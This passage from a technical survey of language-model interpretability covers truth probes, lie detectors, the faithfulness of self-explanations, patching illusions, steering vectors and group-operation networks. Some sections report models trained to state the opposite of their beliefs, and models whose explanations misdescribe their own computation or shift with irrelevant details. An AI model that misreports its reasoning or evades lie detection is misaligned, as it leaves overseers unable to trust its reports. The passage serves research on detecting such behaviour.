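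They also question whether the results are stable across prompts. Accuracy on Chinchilla improved on a set of questions about common misconceptions when they told the model to interpret each question literally. They argue that this instruction should make no difference to a method that detects knowledge. Their argument goes a little too far, since the instruction might change how the model understands the questions, and other models showed less systematic differences. But the researcher still has to choose a prompt, and has no principled way to do so without labels.

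### Which consistent feature is the truth?

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) tested CCS without added distractions. It used plain sentences and their negations, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", with a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Training reached very low losses, but accuracy was only 50% to 57%. At two of the three layers reported, the probe had learned to detect negation. At the last layer, for example, it gave sentences without a negation an average probability of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035. CCS subtracts each group's average activation, which should have hidden this difference from a linear probe, but these probes had an extra layer and could use less direct traces of it.

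Better normalisation might fix that, but Levinstein and Herrmann think the difficulty is more basic. For any statement $x$ and any property $P$ that it might have,

$$\Pr(x\wedge P)+\Pr(\neg x\vee\neg P)=1.$$

A probe for "true and commonly believed" can therefore be just as consistent as a probe for "true". Requiring the probabilities to obey further laws would rule out some properties but still leave many besides truth. Labels don't fully solve the problem either, because people can label only statements whose truth they already know, and for those statements "true" and "commonly believed" mostly coincide. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on labelled statements, nearly all without negations, then tested them on negated scientific facts. The probes were 37% to 41% accurate, worse than guessing.

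An accurate probe might not reveal what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone whose uncle is always wrong about stock prices. Reversing his advice produces excellent forecasts, but they are not his opinions. Similarly, a probe can extract accurate information from a model without showing that the model uses it.

In a 2022 essay on the method's place in AI safety research, Burns argues that methods that search without labels scale better than supervised ones and might recover beliefs that go beyond what humans know. He also expects a model to contain only a few features that behave like truth, so researchers could list them and pick out the right one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there would be only a few. Representing what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet, and each of these sets of beliefs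 is roughly consistent.

Other researchers have tried to repair the method. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) allows for the possibility that the most prominent feature isn't knowledge. It clusters the activations and normalises each cluster separately, which should remove a distracting feature that divides the data. This improved accuracy in several settings. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) replaces the single probe with a set of perpendicular directions and scores each one for consistency. The researcher can then see whether several features satisfy the consistency requirement, which the paper counts as an advantage because it makes the method useful for more than truth. This is a good answer to the charge that CCS picks the wrong feature without revealing it, but the researcher still has to decide which direction is the truth, because the scores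 can't identify it.

### Truth probes in newer models

The failure on negated sentences may be partly specific to older models. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes transferred well across simple logical changes, and suggests that generalisation depends more on the language model than on the probe. However, its standard for success is low, since a probe only has to do better than chance on negated statements.

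How well a probe works on new kinds of statements also depends on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 on, the probes separated true from false almost perfectly on new statements of this kind. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 almost always scored false statements higher than true ones. A probe would produce this pattern if it only detected whether a city and a country belong together. Probes trained the same way on the middle and later layers also worked on negations.

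An earlier study had explained the failure by describing two directions, a general truth direction and one that reverses when a statement is negated. Poulis and colleagues found that the balance between them changes with depth. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general one for about 10%. At layer 12, which the earlier study had examined, the two were equal, and in later layers the general direction accounted for more. This finding makes it more plausible that the model computes something like truth for simple facts, but it doesn't explain Levinstein and Herrmann's results, which came from the last layers of their model.

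The evidence for a single truth direction is weaker for harder tasks. Probes for arithmetic and counting worked only at later layers, and their directions settled less clearly. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained probes on different datasets and found that most pairs of probe directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5. Probes transferred only between tasks with similar directions. Poulis and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on more than 40 datasets at once improved generalisation, so varied data helps, at least when labels are available.

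The original problem remains when there are no labels. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested CCS and several newer methods on data in which truth was not the most prominent feature. One dataset contained political claims labeled for both accuracy and political leaning. Most methods identified the leaning rather than the accuracy, even though the prompt asked about accuracy. Combining several directions avoided this error on the political claims but not a similar one on reader comments.

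*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* describes a case in which repetition produced the agreement. In one method, the model labels some examples, and its labels go into the prompt for the next round. When the data included political opinions that have no correct answer, the labels converged until the model labeled every liberal opinion correct. The researchers warn that people would not notice such failures in practice, because they would use these methods where they have no labels to check against.

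Detecting lies is harder still. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested four lie detectors on 31 models that had been told to lie, and all four did better on more capable models. But on 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believe, the detectors that used activations or output probabilities did much worse. Only a judge that read the models' written reasoning still did well, with an accuracy of 0.82 (chance is 0.5). Cooney attributes part of this accuracy to how the models were selected, which favoured those that revealed their beliefs in their reasoning. Whether such a judge works elsewhere depends on how well a model's text describes what it does.

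### How a model says it added 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic compared a model's explanation of its answer with a trace of its computation. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the one, and add the tens.

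The trace showed two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the sum, at around 92. The other worked only on the last digits, where a unit that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 promoted answers ending in 5. Later layers combined the two into 95. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process. If so, it would probably give the same wrong schoolbook account however anyone worded the question.

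The evidence for the two paths is good but incomplete. To make the trace, the researchers replaced part of the network with a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts a layer's output from a large dictionary of units. On varied text, the substitute network chose the same next token as the original only about half the time, so the researchers added correction terms for each prompt they studied to make the outputs match. They also fixed the attention patterns, which determine which tokens exchange information. The trace can't explain those patterns, and the corrections could hide something relevant. The dictionary may also divide the computation wrongly, as SAEs do when one latent absorbs part of another.

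Interventions on the original network support the last-digit path. The unit for 6 and 9 was also active in different kinds of text, such as tables of measurements in which the next number was a sum. When the researchers replaced it with the unit for 9 and 9, the model's answer rose by three. This shows that the network uses the unit roughly as its label suggests. The result does not by itself rule out carrying, because 6 + 9 and 9 + 9 both carry a one, so the schoolbook method would also raise the answer by three.

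### Self-consistency and faithfulness

Most tests of self-explanations use only a model's inputs and outputs. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that these tests measure self-consistency, which is whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other. They consider self-consistency necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because a model could produce its answers and its explanations by separate internal processes. Consistency across prompts is not always necessary, however, because if rewording a question makes the model use a different method, faithful explanations of the two answers should differ.

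Parcalabescu and Frank ran existing tests on the same 11 models and five tasks. Some of the tests change the question, for instance by adding a suggested answer to the prompt. The model fails that test if it adopts the suggestion without mentioning it. Other tests alter the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, for instance by inserting a mistake. If the answer stays the same, this is taken to mean that the model was not relying on its written reasoning.

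The tests disagreed widely. On one task, between 1% and 65% of explanations from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model passed, depending on the test. Tests can disagree like this when a model hardly reacts to changes in its prompt. GPT-2 is one such model, and on the same task it passed the planted-suggestion test 100% of the time and the inserted-mistake test 0% of the time. Keeping the same answer counts as passing the first test and failing the second, so neither score is evidence about GPT-2's explanations.

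Parcalabescu and Frank propose a measure that comes closer to measuring the model's computation. For each word of the question, they estimate a Shapley value, which is the word's average effect on the output when added to various subsets of the other words. They estimate these values separately for the answer and the explanation, then compare the two lists by cosine similarity. A score of 1 means that each word had the same relative influence on both. Most average scores were between about −0.2 and 0.2.

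They still call this a measure of self-consistency, and the addition case shows why. The answer 95 and the explanation about carrying both depend on the numbers 36 and 59, so the two lists could match well even though the explanation describes the wrong steps.

### Explanations that help predict behaviour

Tests with planted suggestions have a further problem, which is that newer models fall for the suggestions less often and so leave less to measure. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure instead whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. They gave 18 models short descriptions, such as a patient's age and symptoms, and asked for a yes-or-no judgement and an explanation. Another model then had to predict the first model's judgement on a similar case that differed in at most two details. It predicted once without the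 explanation and once with it. If $A_0$ and $A_1$ are its accuracies without and with the explanation, the score is

$$\frac{A_1-A_0}{1-A_0},$$

the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides. An explanation that raised accuracy from 70% to 80% would score one third.

Across 7,000 pairs of cases, with five predictors, every model's explanations helped, with scores from 11.0% to 36.5%. Mayne and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they used the models' written reasoning instead of their explanations. Qwen3-32B's explanations scored 35.6%, but part of the shortfall arose because the model gave varying answers to the same question. Even someone who knew its most likely answer to every question would have scored 77.8%.

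Many explanations were nevertheless seriously wrong. In about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether to drive on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It drove on and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved.

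The explanations' predictive value might come from general knowledge of the subject rather than any knowledge the model has of itself. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model that had given the same answer but belonged to a different family. The original explanations did better for all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which is evidence that a model's explanations contain something specific to that model. But the substitutes still provided 88% to 95% of the benefit, so most of what made the explanations useful was available to a model with no access to the first model's reasoning.

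The remaining advantage also has more than one possible source. A model may have some access to its own computation, as Mayne and colleagues believe. Or it may have a general tendency, such as treating chest pain as more important than age, that influences both its explanations and its later judgements. In the second case, an explanation would correctly name something the judgement depends on without describing how the model reached that judgement.

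*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) separates an explanation's utility, meaning whether it helps people achieve their goals, from its faithfulness. Predictive gain is direct evidence of utility for anyone who needs to anticipate a model's judgements. It is limited evidence about mechanism, because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. For example, anyone who can add will predict a model's correct sums without help, so the carrying story and the two-path account would both have zero predictive gain on those sums.

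An intervention could distinguish the two accounts. Suppose a researcher replaced the unit for "6 and 9" with one for "1 and 2" while the model was adding 36 and 59. The last digits would then give 3, with nothing to carry. If the model carries, it should answer 83. If it combines the last digit with a separate estimate of about 92, it should answer 93.

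## Interventions that work reliably on the wrong unit

Replacing the unit for "6 and 9" would settle the matter only if the network then kept working as usual. Researchers typically use interventions to answer the complaint that labels and probes show only correlations, and interventions do show effects. But they put the network into a state that the researcher has chosen and that ordinary inputs may never produce. The output can then change exactly as the researcher predicted, on every input, through a mechanism that the network never uses without the intervention.

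### A patch through an unused value

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can happen when researchers patch a single direction instead of a whole activation. Such a patch measures how much of the direction one input's activation contains and gives another input's activation the same amount. Everything perpendicular to the direction stays as it was. If $v$ is the direction, with length 1, $h_A$ the activation that supplies the value and $h_B$ the one that receives it, the result is

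$$h_B+(v\cdot h_A-v\cdot h_B)\,v.$$

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, $(a,b)$. The number $a$ is 1 if the input has some feature and −1 if it doesn't. Later layers don't use $a$. They output $b$, which is 0 on every real input. This part of the network therefore encodes the feature but doesn't use it.

A researcher now patches from $(1,0)$ into $(-1,0)$ along $v=(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. The activations' components along $v$ are $1/\sqrt{2}$ and $-1/\sqrt{2}$, which differ by $\sqrt{2}$. Adding $\sqrt{2}\,v=(1,1)$ to $(-1,0)$ gives $(0,1)$, and the output rises from 0 to 1. Patching the other way gives $(0,-1)$ and an output of −1. The output follows the source input's feature whenever the two inputs differ in it, and stays at 0 whenever they agree. A direction that really carried the feature to the output would produce the same results.

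Makelov and colleagues call the direction of $a$ disconnected and the direction of $b$ dormant. The patch writes half of the difference in $a$ into $b$. Patching along either direction alone doesn't change the output, because patching along $(1,0)$ changes only $a$, which later layers ignore, and patching along $(0,1)$ replaces one 0 with another. Patching the whole activation turns $(-1,0)$ into $(1,0)$ and also leaves the output at 0.

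Repeating the experiment on new inputs doesn't expose the error, because $b$ is 0 on all of them. Searching again for the best direction doesn't expose it either. Makelov and colleagues prove that, under the assumptions of this example, the equal mixture of disconnected and dormant directions has the largest effect of any such mixture. Distributed alignment search (DAS), a popular method, trains a direction so that patching it changes the output as the researcher's hypothesis predicts, so it is likely to find a mixture like this one if the mixture has a strong effect.

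### Names and landmarks

Makelov and colleagues found the pattern in GPT-2 on a task called indirect object identification. The model reads a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went to the park, and Tom gave a ball to" and should continue with "Anna". Earlier researchers had traced this ability to a circuit of attention heads. Some heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in later layers use this to choose the other name. The MLP in layer 8, the part of the layer that processes each token separately, contributed almost nothing.

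They used DAS to look for the position of the names in both the hidden activation of this MLP and the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The scores below are the percentage of the model's log-odds preference for the right name that a patch removed. At 100% the model has no preference on average, and above 100% it prefers the wrong name.

| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
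|---|---|---|
| The direction DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that later components read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP's hidden activation has 3,072 numbers, but its output has only 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation are disconnected, meaning that changes along them don't affect the output. When Makelov and colleagues removed the disconnected part of the direction in the MLP, the direction lost most of its effect. Patching the whole MLP made the model slightly more confident in the right name. The direction in the residual stream passed both tests.

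The MLP direction also worked on new names, objects and sentence templates, so it was not a fluke of the training sentences. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, they found a direction with an even stronger effect. Like the readable latents in random transformers, such a direction can exist without any learned mechanism in the part of the network it seems to describe. They expect to find such directions in any MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream.

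Their other example was factual recall in GPT-2 XL. They could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome by patching one direction of an MLP activation with its value from a sentence about the Colosseum. The effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of that direction, and patching the whole MLP activation did almost nothing.

### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to both the evidence and the word "illusion". The MLP patch changed the model's answer on only 4.2% of the sentences, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. A score based on log odds can show a large effect even when the answer stays the same. For example, a patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of the preference without changing the answer.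 Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components usually contribute to one signal, so three patches of this size could together change the answer.

The criticism of the factual recall experiment is harder to answer. Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that a direction fitted this way may simply return one memorised answer. The experiment on names does not have this weakness.

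Wu and colleagues argue mainly from distributed representations, in which a network spreads one variable over many neurons. Such a representation need not avoid the directions that later layers ignore. A good direction will therefore usually have a disconnected part, which lies along those ignored directions, and may lose much of its effect without it. They show this in a toy network from the original paper. The network turns an input $x$ into the hidden activation $(x,0,x)$ and outputs twice the middle number plus the last, which is $x$. Makelov and colleagues regard the last number as the true carrier of $x$ and the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ as illusory, although patching either one from an input $x'$ gives the output $x'$. When Wu and colleagues removed the disconnected part of the supposedly true direction, only 20% of the effect remained.

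The same calculation leaves 40% for the illusory direction, so in this network the test ranks the two directions in the wrong order. If we rescale what remains of each direction to length 1, as the patching formula requires, both keep 100%, because the network's output depends on only one direction and that direction is all that remains of either candidate. This makes the toy network a poor place to try the test. In GPT-2, where the MLP writes to 768 dimensions, the test did separate the two directions that DAS found.

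The two-number example can also be read in a way more favorable to Wu and colleagues, with the activation representing the feature twice, along $(1,1)$ and along $(1,-1)$. Patching along $(1,1)$ moves the output up by 1 and patching along $(1,-1)$ moves it down by 1, and normally the two cancel. Makelov and colleagues concede that they cannot rule this out for any single MLP. They find it implausible that nearly every MLP on the path contains strong signals that cancel almost exactly, especially since random weights give the same result. Wu and colleagues would regard a well-supported case as interesting evidence of latent causal structure. The two sides are not far apart, and Atticus Geiger is an author of both the reply and Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), the published version of the original paper.

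Part of the disagreement disappears once the claim is specific. A successful patch proves that a direction can control the output. Whether the network uses that direction when it processes real inputs depends on whether the value that carries the effect ever changes on those inputs. If $b$ differs from 0 on some natural sentences and the output changes with it, the pathway is part of the network's normal working. If $b$ is 0 on all of them, the network doesn't use the pathway, however one describes the arithmetic.

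### Planted pathways

In a real network, nobody knows beforehand where to look for $b$. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, therefore planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models gave the same answers as before, but certain interventions could activate them. Switching a pathway off showed whether a successful intervention had depended on it.

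When distributed alignment search (DAS) was trained on a task that required choosing "he" or "she", 81% to 100% of its successes came mainly through the planted pathways, as long as those pathways worked by pushing single neurons outside their normal range. On subject-verb agreement in GPT-2, where the model's own signal is strong, that share was at most 7%. DAS seems to use whichever pathway is easier to find. In GPT-2, adding a training penalty for unusual activity in later layers cut the share on the pronoun task to under 5%. DAS still succeeded on 87% to 89% of the examples, so the network's own pathway had been available all along.

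Checking whether the patched activation looks unnatural is not enough. Liu and Chen tried this with two common distance measures, and on the pronoun task both did worse than chance at picking out the successes that relied on a planted pathway. The toy network suggests one reason. Patching the supposedly true direction in that network gives $(x,0,x')$, which is also an activation that no input produces.

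A downstream test worked better. It reruns each successful intervention while keeping every later MLP neuron within the range it has when the model gives the same answer naturally, and measures how much of the intervention's effect on the decision disappears. In the two-number example, this would hold $b$ at 0 and remove the whole effect. For pathways that pushed single neurons out of range, the test scored a wrong-route success higher than a genuine one 82% to 100% of the time. It was unreliable when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. In those cases, the figure for the three larger models was 39% to 70%, where chance is 50%.

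In models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of standard interventions' successes depended on neurons outside their range. The exception was a version of DAS that is barred from using the most prominent directions. When Liu and Chen excluded one such direction in Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of this version's 154 successes on subject-verb agreement looked suspicious. They call these cases candidates because the true mechanism behind them is unknown.

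### When a part does more than the whole

Patching the whole activation exposed the MLP direction in GPT-2, and Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, applied this comparison on a large scale. Their starting point is a simple formula. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two activations and $w$ the gradient of the output, which gives its sensitivity to each number. For small changes, patching along a direction $d$ changes the output by

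$$(w\cdot d)(d\cdot\Delta).$$

These effects, summed over a full set of perpendicular directions, equal $w\cdot\Delta$, the effect of patching the whole activation. In the two-number example, $\Delta=(2,0)$ and $w=(0,1)$. Patching the direction $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ has an effect of 1, patching $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$ has an effect of −1, and patching both has no effect. Patching one direction can have a larger effect than patching the whole activation only if the other directions have a combined effect in the opposite direction. A larger effect is therefore not evidence that the direction isolates the feature more cleanly.

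Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS at 18,221 places, each a layer and a part of the sentence, in six models with up to a billion parameters. At 16,489 of these places, DAS changed the output significantly more, averaged over three training runs, than patching the whole activation did. At 4,300 places, DAS had an effect even though patching the whole activation had no detectable positive effect, either alone or together with one other part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the entire input. When they instead trained DAS to match the effect of patching the whole activation, its effect came close to that value. The excess therefore comes largely from the training objective, which is the same in every run. DAS produces this excess with a single linear direction, without the flexible mappings that can match almost any network to any algorithm.

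A direction can have a larger effect than the whole activation without being illusory. The residual-stream direction in GPT-2 had an effect of 140.7%, against 123.6% for the whole activation, but Makelov and colleagues have other evidence that it is faithful. For example, the heads known to supply the position signal write to it, and it is close to the direction that the later heads read.

These results and Liu and Chen's can both be true, even though Liu and Chen found very little reliance on unusual activity in unmodified models. They constrained only MLP neurons at the last token. At the 4,300 places, Tanyel and Ayvaz removed three quarters of the total effect by holding the attention patterns fixed, and Liu and Chen's test would miss much of that effect.

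### Where a fact is and where an edit works

Researchers also use lasting changes to a model's weights as evidence about mechanisms. They locate a fact in some layer, edit that layer, and treat a successful edit as confirmation of the location. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this reasoning on 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters.

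To locate a fact they used causal tracing. The researcher adds random noise to the model's representation of the subject, so that the model can no longer answer. For a prompt about the location of the Space Needle, noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original activations in a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the probability returns:

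$$\frac{p_{\text{restored}}-p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{original}}-p_{\text{noised}}}.$$

In causal tracing, layers that restore much of the answer apparently carry the information. To edit a fact, Hase and colleagues used ROME, which changes one MLP weight matrix so that the model gives a new, false answer. ROME's developers chose the layer it edits partly because causal tracing showed large average effects there.

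ROME edits layer 6 of GPT-J by default. Edits at that layer worked slightly less well on facts with a stronger tracing effect there (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was near zero. The edited layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

ROME's high success rate makes these figures less dramatic than they look. The average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to explain. Much of the 94.7% may reflect failure at the last layer. But Hase and colleagues also tested three other editing procedures and several other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, and tracing never explained more than a further 3.2% of the variation. It helped most when the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite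 a noised subject, which is nearly the situation that tracing creates. Even then, the choice of layer predicted the edit's success much better.

This refutes the assumption that an edit works best where tracing finds the fact. A successful edit also does little to confirm a tracing result, because the edit would usually have succeeded in other layers too. Causal tracing may still show where a model carries information about a fact. Hase and colleagues think that tracing and editing answer different questions, and that information written in one layer can override what the model has accumulated in others. Their results cover short English statements of fact in two older models.

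Makelov and colleagues propose a mechanism for the mismatch. They approximated ROME's edits to GPT-2 XL with interventions on single directions, which were very similar to the edits in layers 20 to 35. When they removed the parts of those directions that don't affect the model's output, the interventions achieved less than 0.1% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability. An edit can therefore work by activating a normally dormant path through a layer, whether or not that layer stored the fact.

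### Averages that hide opposite effects

The interventions described so far worked on most inputs, but through the wrong route. An intervention can also appear to work in general when it works only on some inputs, because researchers usually report an average. The table below uses invented numbers to show the changes in log odds from two steering vectors, each meant to raise a model's preference for one answer.

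| Share of inputs | Vector A | Vector B |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | +0.5 | +2.0 |
| 30% | +0.5 | 0 |
| 30% | +0.5 | −1.0 |
| Average | +0.5 | +0.5 |

Vector B has no effect or the opposite of the intended effect on 60% of the inputs, but its average effect is very stable. In 95% of random samples of 100 inputs, the average would fall between about 0.25 and 0.75, and it would almost never be negative. The consistency measure that Barez and colleagues propose would not detect the problem either, because a prompt gets a perfect score if vector B has an effect of −1 under every wording.

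An informal note, *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, describes two real cases. In one, an SAE latent seemed important for indirect object identification across the whole dataset but was involved only when the names appeared in one of their two possible orders. In the other, the average effect of a steering vector for a dataset about gun rights rose smoothly with the vector's strength, while many individual examples moved the wrong way. The note recommends reporting the variance next to the mean, but warns against removing examples to make the variance look small, which amounts to choosing the data to fit the result.

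The problem is common in steering. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) tested vectors built from several types of prompt, each with 250 training and 500 test examples per dataset. Every type raised the average preference for the intended answer, but 29% to 43% of all test examples moved in the opposite direction, as did about half of those in the six datasets that were hardest to steer.

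A steering vector is typically the average difference between a model's activations on examples with and without some behaviour. The same paper found that steering was stronger and fewer examples moved the wrong way when the individual differences pointed in similar directions, so disagreement among them is a useful warning sign. Agreement was informative because researchers measured it between single examples. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) adds that on datasets that are easy to steer, the average also stabilises with fewer examples.

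With enough examples, though, nearly any such average settles. Suppose all the differences have length 1 and any two of them have an average cosine of $c$. The vector computed from $n$ examples then has a cosine of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{c}{c+(1-c)/n}}$$

with the vector that unlimited data would give. If $c$ is only 0.1, this is 0.73 for ten examples but 0.98 for 250. Two researchers with 250 examples each would get almost the same vector and could both conclude that they had found a well-defined direction, although the examples behind it hardly agree.

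Some directions consistently have the opposite effect from the one their labels suggest. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) reports directions in the outputs of attention heads that distinguish well between texts with and without a concept. Adding more of such a direction makes the model express the concept less, and the effect grows fairly steadily with the strength of steering. The claim that steering along these directions has a consistent effect is true and would hold up in repeated tests, but a researcher who used the label to predict that effect would be wrong each time.

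## Different algorithms that fit the same repeated findings

A researcher can also describe every unit correctly and still be wrong about what the network does with them, because different algorithms can use the same units.

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data would determine its value. An explanation is likewise identifiable if no rival explanation would produce the same evidence. The two programs that add up the numbers from 1 to $n$, one by looping and one by a formula, are not identifiable from their outputs, even after a million runs. The theorem that Song and colleagues adapted gives conditions under which a dictionary of directions is identifiable, but a dictionary lists only the parts, not how the network combines them.

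### Multiplying permutations

The clearest examples come from networks small enough to study completely. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks with one hidden layer to combine permutations, which are ways of rearranging a row of items. The network receives two permutations, $a$ and $b$, and must output the single permutation, written $ab$, that has the same effect as $b$ followed by $a$. The 120 permutations of five items are an example of what mathematicians call a group.

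Three items at the corners of an equilateral triangle are enough to show the mathematics. Each of the six permutations of the items moves the triangle onto itself: one leaves it in place, two rotate it by 120 or 240 degrees, and three reflect it, each swapping two corners. Every movement $a$ has a $2\times2$ matrix $\rho(a)$, and multiplying the matrices combines the movements, so $\rho(a)\rho(b)=\rho(ab)$. An assignment of matrices with this property is called a representation of the group.

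Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the networks look up $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiply them, and give each possible answer $c$ the score

$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(ab)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big),$$

where $c^{-1}$ undoes $c$ and the trace, $\mathrm{tr}$, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If $c$ is the right answer, the product is the matrix for doing nothing, which has a trace of 2. An answer that differs from $ab$ by a swap scores 0, and one that differs by a rotation scores −1.

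The researchers had several kinds of evidence. In their main network, trained on five items, the traces of two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the output scores. The input weights used only 17 of 120 possible directions, as many as the entries of those two representations require. The researchers could recover the matrix of the product almost perfectly from the hidden neurons. When they deleted the part of the neurons' activity corresponding to this matrix for the larger representation, the network did worse than guessing. They then repeated the analysis on seven groups, with two network designs and four seeds each. Networks trained from different seeds learned different representations, but every network learned some.

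Chughtai and colleagues did not work out in detail how the neurons multiply matrices. A single ReLU neuron adds its inputs and cannot multiply them. The product's matrix accounted for 11.3% of the variation in the neurons for the larger representation, and the separate matrices for $a$ and $b$ accounted for 76.7%.

### The same neurons without matrix multiplication

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network on the same task but concluded that it used a different algorithm. They noticed that most neurons received nearly the same input from every permutation within certain sets, called cosets. For example, one coset contains all the permutations that move the item in position 1 to position 3.

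With three items, a neuron can test for this coset by addition. Suppose $b$ moves the first item to position $k$, and $a$ moves whatever is in position $m$ to position 3. Then $ab$ moves the first item to position 3 exactly when $k=m$. The three positions have the values $v=(1,0,-1)$, and the neuron adds $v_k$ from $b$ and $-v_m$ from $a$. The total is zero exactly when $k=m$. ReLU also turns negative totals into zero, so a second neuron with the signs reversed is needed to detect them. Whenever either neuron is active, the output layer lowers the score of every answer that moves the first item to position 3. With one such pair of neurons for each of the nine combinations of starting and final position, only the right answer receives no penalty.

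This algorithm doesn't multiply matrices, yet someone looking for representations would find them. Because the values 1, 0 and −1 add up to zero, the neuron's input from $b$ is a weighted sum of the entries of $\rho(b)$, and the same is true of $a$. The recovered matrices don't show whether the network multiplies matrices either. A single linear step turns the hidden layer into the answer, so the hidden layer must contain information about the product, however the network computed it.

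The output scores are just as ambiguous. Suppose a network scored each answer $c$ by counting the cosets of this kind that contain both $ab$ and $c$. This count is the number of items that $ab$ and $c$ move to the same place, which is 3 for the right answer, 1 for an answer that differs by a swap, and 0 for one that differs by a rotation. The count always equals the trace plus 1. The same relation holds for five items and the $4\times4$ matrices that the networks learned most often. Stander and colleagues prove a more general connection between shared cosets and traces, and conclude that the outputs follow the traces because the network is in effect counting cosets.

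Stander and colleagues also had results that the matrix account does not predict. In 228 networks, most neurons hardly varied within a coset. Neurons for the same coset had similar output weights, with an average correlation of 0.81. For neurons whose cosets came from related but different subgroups, the average was about zero, although such neurons often shared a representation. They then changed the networks in ways that should help or harm a coset algorithm, and every result matched their expectations. For instance, replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which should make it easier to tell a zero total from any other, lowered the networks' loss.

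### A third account and a proof

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated those interventions on networks that could not be using cosets. They trained the networks to add numbers modulo 53, where the count returns to 0 after 52. Because 53 is prime, this group has only trivial subgroups and so no useful cosets. The table shows the average accuracy after each intervention.

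| Change to the network | Permutations of five items (Stander) | Addition modulo 53 (Wu) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the two inputs' embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's contribution | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with a mean of 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with a mean of −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

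Every intervention affected both kinds of network in the same direction. The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but passing these tests was weak evidence for it, because networks with a different algorithm also passed.

Wu and colleagues concluded that both earlier descriptions of single neurons were right and that neither explained how the neurons work together. In the three-item example, the missing facts are that there is a neuron for every combination of starting and final position, and that all nine neurons use the same values $v$. Apart from a constant, the score of answer $c$ is then

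$$-\sum_{k}\mathrm{ReLU}\big(v_{\pi(k)}-v_k\big),\qquad \pi=a^{-1}c\,b^{-1}.$$

If $c$ is right, $\pi$ leaves everything in place and the score is 0. If $c$ is wrong, $\pi$ moves at least one position to a higher value, and the score is negative. The neurons with reversed signs are no longer necessary, since any rearrangement that lowers some values must raise others. This also explains the result with the absolute value. ReLU of a number is half the number plus half its absolute value, and the half-numbers cancel in the sum, so replacing ReLU with the absolute value doubles the scores.

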